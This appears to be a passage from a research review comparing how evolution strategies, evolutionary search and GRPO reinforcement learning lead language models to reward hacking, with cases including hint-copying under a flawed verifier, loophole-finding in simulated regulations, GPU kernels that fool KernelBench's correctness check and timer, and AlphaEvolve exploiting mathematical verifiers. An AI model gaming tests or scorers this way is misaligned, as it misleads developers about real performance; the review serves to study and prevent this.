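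*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) disputes the word "forgetting". It reports that performance on earlier tasks drifts and often recovers during ES training, and that reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. Cognizant, whose lab ran the conciseness experiment, says in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) that new research has reduced the drift.

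The dispute matters here because Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with ES are less likely to lose ethical guardrails. A long training run could avoid every reward hack and still damage behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. The MMLU and HellaSwag results show that low KL divergence on eight short questions is weak evidence about the rest of the model, although neither benchmark tests guardrails.

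### Whether ES avoids hacks by exploring less

A method that tries fewer unusual answers will find fewer hacks and fewer good solutions. ES may have avoided the nonsense replies because it tried fewer unusual answers. With the smaller noise scale, its KL divergence was only 0.274, so it had not moved far from a model that answers in ordinary words.

The results at the larger noise scale count against this explanation. ES's divergence was 0.813, close to the 0.861 of GRPO's clean runs without a penalty, and ES still produced no nonsense. But the GRPO figure excludes the hacked runs, so it is unclear how far GRPO had to move to start hacking.

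Distance from the starting model is also a poor guide to how easily a method hacks its reward, because a model can move a long way without reaching a flaw in the reward, or reach one almost immediately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much the scores can mislead that depends on this distance, but shows that distance alone can't rank methods by vulnerability. In a worked example, the location of the scoring error changes which behaviour each method favours.

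Results on harder tasks suggest that ES can find answers the starting model rarely gives. Qiu and colleagues used ES to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the model received as grids of numbers. They also raised a smaller model's accuracy on 4×4 Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%. They didn't run GRPO on either task.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two methods more directly, using the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem is correct. It reports broader coverage from ES than from GRPO and gives a theoretical reason. If one of 30 copies of a model always gives a rare answer and the others never do, asking each copy once is sure to find it. Thirty samples from a single model that gives the answer one time in 30 would find it only 64% of the time.

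The same calculation applies if the rare answer is a hack. So ES may explore less than GRPO when a hack takes one unlikely token, and more when a hack takes a consistent change in how the model answers. A larger test would need several loopholes of different lengths, some of which earn more reward than honest work. No such test of ES on model weights, or replication of the conciseness experiment, seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

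### How GRPO amplifies a hack the model already uses

In the conciseness experiment, GRPO had to find the hack. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied what happens when the model already uses one. Their *verifier*, a program that checks answers automatically, accepted some wrong answers.

The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint in which those two digits were right but at least one other digit was wrong. Copying the hint therefore earned full reward for a wrong answer.

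Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on examples that included correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using only 320 responses per run. The figures are averages over five runs on test prompts.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
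| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks as a share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs changed in the same direction. Hacks rose from about 39% to 97% of all answers. Roughly half of the additional hacks replaced answers the verifier had been rejecting, and the rest replaced correct ones.

The reward gave GRPO no reason to prefer a hack to a correct answer, since both earned 1. Moya and colleagues explain the shift with an equation for idealised training in very small steps. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are hacks. The log-odds of a hack among accepted answers, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, change at the rate

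$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers.

The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also pushes the model toward hacks, and negative if it pushes the model away from them. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so a hack that is already common tends to become more common. This growth stops when the verifier accepts everything, because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls to zero.

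The share of accepted answers that are hacks at the start of training can decide the outcome. In simpler simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout training when that share was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and rose throughout when it was 10%.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also found that training can either suppress or amplify a hack. Depending on one feature of the task, GRPO lowered the share of hacks among accepted answers by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 66. With plain gradient training, the share rose when one policy learned all the prompts together but stayed below its starting level when each prompt had its own policy. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a hack it learns on one can spread to the others.

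A KL penalty helps only if the starting model behaves well. It worked in the conciseness experiment because the original Qwen model doesn't normally answer in nonsense. In *Wrong the Same Way*, a strong penalty kept the model close to its original mix of correct answers and hacks. In a case where training without the penalty would have reduced the hacks, adding it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. If the starting model hacks in more than half of its accepted answers, as it did for Moya and colleagues, a penalty will tend to preserve the hacking.

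Moya and colleagues did not test ES. With narrow noise and sampled answers, ES follows nearly the same gradient as policy-gradient training, so it should amplify a common hack in much the same way. With wide noise, the result would also depend on whether changes to the weights disrupt hacks or correct answers more. Such changes may well disrupt copying a hint less than working out six replacements, and ES would then favour the hack.

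No method that learns only from the reward can avoid hacks on every task. Moya and colleagues prove that if a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, the training record looks the same whichever of the two is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts both answer A and answer B, and ES settles on A while GRPO settles on B. ES looks safe if A is correct, but it would make the same updates if B were correct, and A would then be the hack. The lack of nonsense in the conciseness experiment must therefore depend on something about that task, such as how easily noise in the weights leads to short ordinary answers.

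## Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on written rules and code

The evolution strategies in the previous section change a language model's weights. A second modern form of evolution leaves the weights fixed and evolves text, such as prompts, plans or programs. A language model writes variations on the best texts so far, a scorer ranks them, and the highest-ranked texts become the examples for the next round. The language model's variations replace the random mutations used in older evolutionary algorithms.

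A random change to a program usually breaks it, while a language model tends to suggest changes that a programmer might make. This makes it harder to tell what the evolutionary search contributes, because the model may be able to produce an exploit before any selection.

The two methods also store a discovery differently. Evolutionary search saves the exact text of an exploit and shows it to the model, which can copy it. GRPO has to make the exploit more likely through weight updates, and may lose it before it appears again. But GRPO's updates also affect how the model handles other tasks, while an evolved text has no effect on them unless someone includes it in the prompt.

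### Known loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 are realistic institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those cases in invented worlds.

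In one of the real cases, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket rules. One of the known loopholes is hidden-city ticketing, where the traveller books a cheaper flight to somewhere further away and gets off at the stopover.

The model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan in ordinary language. It is prompted to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator: it identifies which actions from a fixed list the plan involves, estimates their consequences and adds up the points. The planning model is not given the list of actions or the rules for their consequences.

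The reinforcement-learning run trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with a variant of GRPO for ten iterations of six plans each. Three other methods had the same budget of 60 plans but left the weights fixed. Best-of-N sampled all its plans from the original model at once. Iterative prompting repeatedly asked the model for new plans and showed it a growing list of closed loopholes. EvoPrompt, the evolutionary method, picked two plans, favoring high scorers, had the language model combine and mutate them, and kept the best plans in its population.

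| Method | Known loopholes covered by the first strategy | Known loopholes covered by all strategies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterative prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

These results are for the 32 real regulations. Precision is the share of a method's strategies that match at least one known loophole.

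The airline case has ten known loopholes, and the percentages are consistent with ten for every regulation, or 320 in total. If that total is right, reinforcement learning found 196 and EvoPrompt found 171. Their first strategies covered 142 and 139, an average of more than four per regulation. This way of counting favours broad plans because a single plan can combine many tricks. One airline plan matched nine of the ten loopholes.

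Precision can be misleading too, because a strategy that exploits a real loophole nobody has closed counts as a miss. But that probably doesn't explain EvoPrompt's lower precision. After Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the reinforcement-learning strategies matched no known loophole, compared with 10.9% for EvoPrompt. A language-model judge also rated EvoPrompt's strategies less feasible, at 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.80 for reinforcement learning. It rated them more harmful if carried out, but Liu and colleagues think this is because many relied on made-up details about the institutions.

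Reinforcement learning no longer led on the planted loopholes. EvoPrompt found 52.4% of them in the realistic institutions and 59.5% in the invented worlds, compared with 52.0% and 52.1% for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N found more than either in the invented worlds, at 60.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations have several weaknesses, while a planted case has its weakness in one place, so there is little left to find after the first success. Another possibility is that the model had read about the real loopholes, and reinforcement learning was better at drawing out that knowledge.

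The model's learning from real regulations carried over to the planted loopholes. The best version trained only on real cases found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on planted ones. That would put it ahead of EvoPrompt on both sets, although picking the best of several saved versions inflates the result, and the training on real regulations was extra.

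### The list of closed loopholes

After each iteration of reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues wrote a new rule against every successful exploit and added it to the prompt. A plan that broke one of these rules earned nothing. Any other valid plan earned

$$R = \eta + q,$$

where $q$ is its rank among the valid plans in its group, scaled from 0 to 1. The bonus $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't.

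The model couldn't keep earning reward with an exploit it had already used, which pushed it toward new behaviour, much as novelty search does. Plain policy-gradient training has no such push, and with fixed rules it would tend to repeat the first exploit that earned high reward. The 61.25% result therefore doesn't show how many loopholes an ordinary GRPO run would find.

It is unclear whether EvoPrompt faced the same pressure from a growing list of rules. The written algorithm starts with the initial list and scores each new plan under the "current" list, but no step adds rules to it. Liu and colleagues state that iterative prompting used the growing list, but they don't say this about EvoPrompt. Even if the list did grow, the algorithm doesn't rescore old plans, so a plan that relied on a closed loophole could keep its high score and continue to produce offspring. Either problem could account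 for some of the eight-point gap.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to weight updates. Their best evidence is that iterative prompting, which used the same growing list of prohibitions as reinforcement learning but no weight updates, found the fewest loopholes. But iterative prompting also did worse than best-of-N, which had no list, so showing a fixed model such a list may be a poor way to search.

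Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. On three of the real regulations, they reset the trained weights every three iterations as a possible defence against loophole-seeking. The share of loopholes found fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. If the search depended on learning accumulated over the whole run, you would expect a larger drop. However, three regulations are a small sample, and the model could still learn between resets.

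A KL penalty didn't help much on these regulations either. The model found between 67% and 73% of the loopholes across five penalty strengths. In the conciseness experiment, a strong enough penalty did prevent the nonsense replies. The difference makes sense if the original model already writes plans that use these loopholes. Sampling temperature had a larger effect. The model found 57% of the loopholes at a temperature of 0.3 and 80% at 1.5.

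The near tie on the first strategy is hard to interpret. The first six plans in the reinforcement-learning run come from the untrained model, so if one of them succeeds, training did not contribute to that success. But iterative prompting starts with the same model and the same rules, and its first strategies covered 12.5 percentage points fewer loopholes. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these figures. If chance or the way they recorded strategies can produce the 12.5-point gap, it could also produce the eight-point gap between reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt.

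### Points awarded by a language model

Because a language model simulates the outcomes, a plan can score well by exploiting a loophole in the rules or by causing the simulator to misread the plan. The second case is closer to an environment bug.

Liu and colleagues had human annotators check the simulator's reading of 64 plans, two to a plan. The annotators accepted the reading in 115 of 128 judgements. In a separate test, the language model that matched strategies to known loopholes agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs.

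Liu and colleagues also tested whether the planning model could predict the simulator's scores. They showed it 441 pairs of plans, each with one plan that had earned points and one that had not, and asked which would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time and mostly chose whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the strategies exploit the rules rather than the simulator's preferences.

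The test is weaker than it looks because a search can exploit a flaw without predicting it. Sims's swimming creatures could not predict errors in the physics simulator, but selection still favoured those that benefited from them. The match with known loopholes is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the simulator's points. The simulator may have rewarded made-up details in EvoPrompt's less plausible plans, and selection may then have kept them.

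### Two scoring bugs in GPU programming

Coding tasks avoid this problem because ordinary software does the scoring. KernelBench is a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. *Kernels* are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. A kernel must produce the same output as a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and its score depends on how much faster it runs than the reference.

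*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary system from the company Sakana AI. The system starts with a working kernel for each task, then shows a language model up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for a better one. Each round, a mix of models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produces four proposals. Some prompts ask the model to combine earlier kernels. According to the February 2025 report, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of more than 50 times on a few operations.

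Some of these speedups were false. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had found that some kernels bypassed the correctness check through a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that evolution with language models is "powerful but can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

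*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a KernelBench bug that fits this account. The scoring program ran the reference implementation first, and the kernel under test could then receive the same block of memory for its output. Any part of that memory the kernel didn't write to still held the correct values. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among those that pass this way.

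In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO on the same benchmark, KernelBench, and the model found a different bug. A GPU can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so a kernel that moved its work to another stream seemed to finish early. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 final kernels did this. The average speedup appeared to be 18 times, although the computation was no faster.

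| | AI CUDA Engineer | CUDA-L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search method | Evolution of programs, fixed weights | GRPO, with earlier kernels in the prompt |
| Flaw | Some kernels escaped the correctness check | The timer missed work on other streams |
| Who noticed | An outside user | The developers |
| Reported extent | "A number of cases" | 82 of 250 kernels |

Li and colleagues fixed the timer so that it waits for every stream. They also found kernels that reduced the size of the problem or reused stored results. GitHub users spotted kernels that put off the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. With fixes for these problems, CUDA-L1's average speedup was 3.12 times and its median was 1.42 times. But *CudaForge* (2025) reports that CUDA-L1 often returns PyTorch's official implementation instead of optimising the kernel.

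These two cases show that both methods can exploit a scoring bug in the same benchmark, but their rates can't be compared because Sakana's statement doesn't give a count and the systems used different models. Li and colleagues came close to a better comparison, but reported no count of exploits. They ran evolutionary search with four fixed models on KernelBench and achieved average speedups of 1.18 to 1.41 times. A count of exploits in these runs, made with the original timer, would have shown whether evolution found the same bug.

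Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, compared a later version of Sakana's evolutionary system with Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The evolutionary system clearly did better on 200 KernelBench tasks, with an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, its average fell to 1.49 times. They attribute much of the original advantage to exploits.

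This is only weak evidence that evolution exploits flaws more than reinforcement learning does, because the conditions favoured that result. The evolutionary system used stronger models, including OpenAI's o3. Kevin also had fewer exploits to find, because its developers had fixed the memory bug before training, by running the new kernel before the reference, and gave zero reward to kernels that called PyTorch's ready-made functions.

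### How a false speedup spreads

CUDA-L1 combines reinforcement learning with a form of evolution. Besides updating the weights, it stores successful kernels and puts two of them in each prompt along with their scores. A false speedup can therefore spread through the weights or the prompt examples.

The system sorts kernels into groups by score and picks group $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp\left((s_i-\mu)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((s_j-\mu)/\tau\right)} .$$

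Here $s_i$ is the group's average score, $\mu$ is the average over all groups, and a smaller $\tau$ gives high scores a greater advantage. Subtracting $\mu$ has no effect, because the factor $\exp(-\mu/\tau)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, although Li and colleagues say it keeps very large scores from dominating. If $\tau$ is 1, a group with a speedup of 18 is about nine million times as likely to be picked as a group with a speedup of 2. Each prompt draws on two different groups, so one of the examples would almost always be a false speedup until someone removed it.

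Sakana's system could spread an exploit in a similar way. It keeps an archive of kernels and retrieves those from related tasks as examples. A kernel that exploited the correctness check would look correct and fast, so the system might well retrieve it as an example for other tasks.

Li and colleagues tried to limit the damage by clipping unusually high rewards and adding a second model that checks any sudden jump in reward against a database of known exploits. The clipping probably helps less than it seems to, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group afterwards. *CUDA Agent* (2026), a later reinforcement-learning system, uses four fixed reward levels instead of the speedup itself, so an absurd speedup earns no more than any other result at the top level.

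Exploits can also dominate because the model can't write an honest solution that scores higher. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often saw it copy the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. A correct kernel scored 0.3 points plus its speedup, so a copy that ran at the original speed scored 1.3. An honest kernel that ran at half that speed would score 0.8, and one that failed would score zero.

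The researchers sampled 16 answers to each task. If one copied the reference and the other 15 failed, the copy would get the highest advantage possible in a group of that size. They switched to a stronger model that could write more working kernels, but it still sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left those that needed the most computation to PyTorch, until the researchers penalised that too.

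### Flawed verifiers in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also evolves programs using a language model whose weights stay fixed. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest arrangement of shapes. A program called a verifier checked and scored each object.

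The researchers, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited the verifier instead of solving the problem. One weakness was checking a condition at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative and the verifier tests it at every thousandth between 0 and 1. The function

$$f(x) = -\sin^2(1000\pi x)$$

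would pass, because it is exactly zero at all of those points. It is negative everywhere else.

In an account reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. One problem required every corner of a polygon to be the same distance from four others, and the first verifier accepted approximately equal distances. Any such tolerance is risky because points packed almost on top of one another are all nearly the same distance apart.

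The language model may not have thought of these exploits itself. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each evolved program is a search procedure that might test millions of objects within its time limit. The language model only has to write a good optimiser, which can then find the verifier's weakness as it searches for higher scores. Georgiev and colleagues also report cheating that exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models, so careful arithmetic alone wouldn't make every verifier safe.

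The experiments included no reinforcement learning on the same problems and no count of the exploits. The results show that exploits are a recurring problem for this kind of evolution, but not that it finds more of them than GRPO would.

### What the language model already knew

GenProg shows that evolution can exploit a scoring program without a language model. It repairs faulty software by deleting, inserting and swapping pieces of code, and favours versions that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes several cases in which GenProg exploited the tests instead of repairing the software. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another project, the correct outputs were in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to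 that candidate and to others in the population.

GenProg could find its exploit through random edits. Deleting code is one of its basic edits, so a few changes can turn a program that returns the wrong output into one that returns nothing. A timing exploit that relies on a second GPU stream takes several coordinated lines of code, which random edits would rarely produce. A language model trained on a lot of GPU code can write those lines in one attempt. Using several streams is also a legitimate way to speed up a program, so a model might try it without targeting the timer and earn a large reward by accident.

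SocioHack offers a rough measure of the model's prior knowledge. Best-of-N, which involves no training or evolution, found 172 of the 320 known loopholes, compared with 171 for EvoPrompt and 196 for reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning on four other open models found between 46% and 52% of the loopholes, compared with 61% for the original model. Changing the model therefore made a difference of up to 15 percentage points, about twice the gap between reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt.

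In a simulation of US drug-patent law, reinforcement learning first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and later others that proposed bills would close. This order suggests that the model may have remembered some of the history, because it could have read about these reforms and searching for points doesn't require following the order of legislation. Alternatively, lawmakers and learners may both turn to the most profitable loopholes first.

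Knowing what is achievable can also help a search find honest solutions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest sets of points with a certain geometric property. Without hints, its sets stayed well above the best known size. When they told it that size was achievable, without explaining how, it eventually produced several constructions that matched it. This suggests that in a harder version of the kernel experiments, a developer's hints could reduce cheating by making honest progress easier, although a strong hint about an impossible target might increase it.

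Search still contributes something beyond what the model already knows. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied language-model agents that repeatedly revise code to improve a visible test score, and also scored the code on hidden tasks. The share of cases in which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% at 10 revision steps to 57.8% at 100. Some of these cases may be ordinary overfitting rather than deliberate use of a flaw, but the increase shows that a longer search can make the problem much worse.

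Nobody seems to have reported how often the original models wrote the same GPU exploits before any selection or training. That rate is needed to tell whether the exploits came from the models' existing knowledge or from the search. If CUDA-L1's starting model had already used extra streams in 1% of its kernels, 300 samples per task would have included at least one such kernel about 95% of the time, and reinforcement learning would only have needed to favour them. If the starting model almost never used extra streams, the 82 kernels would be much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can find a bug by itself.
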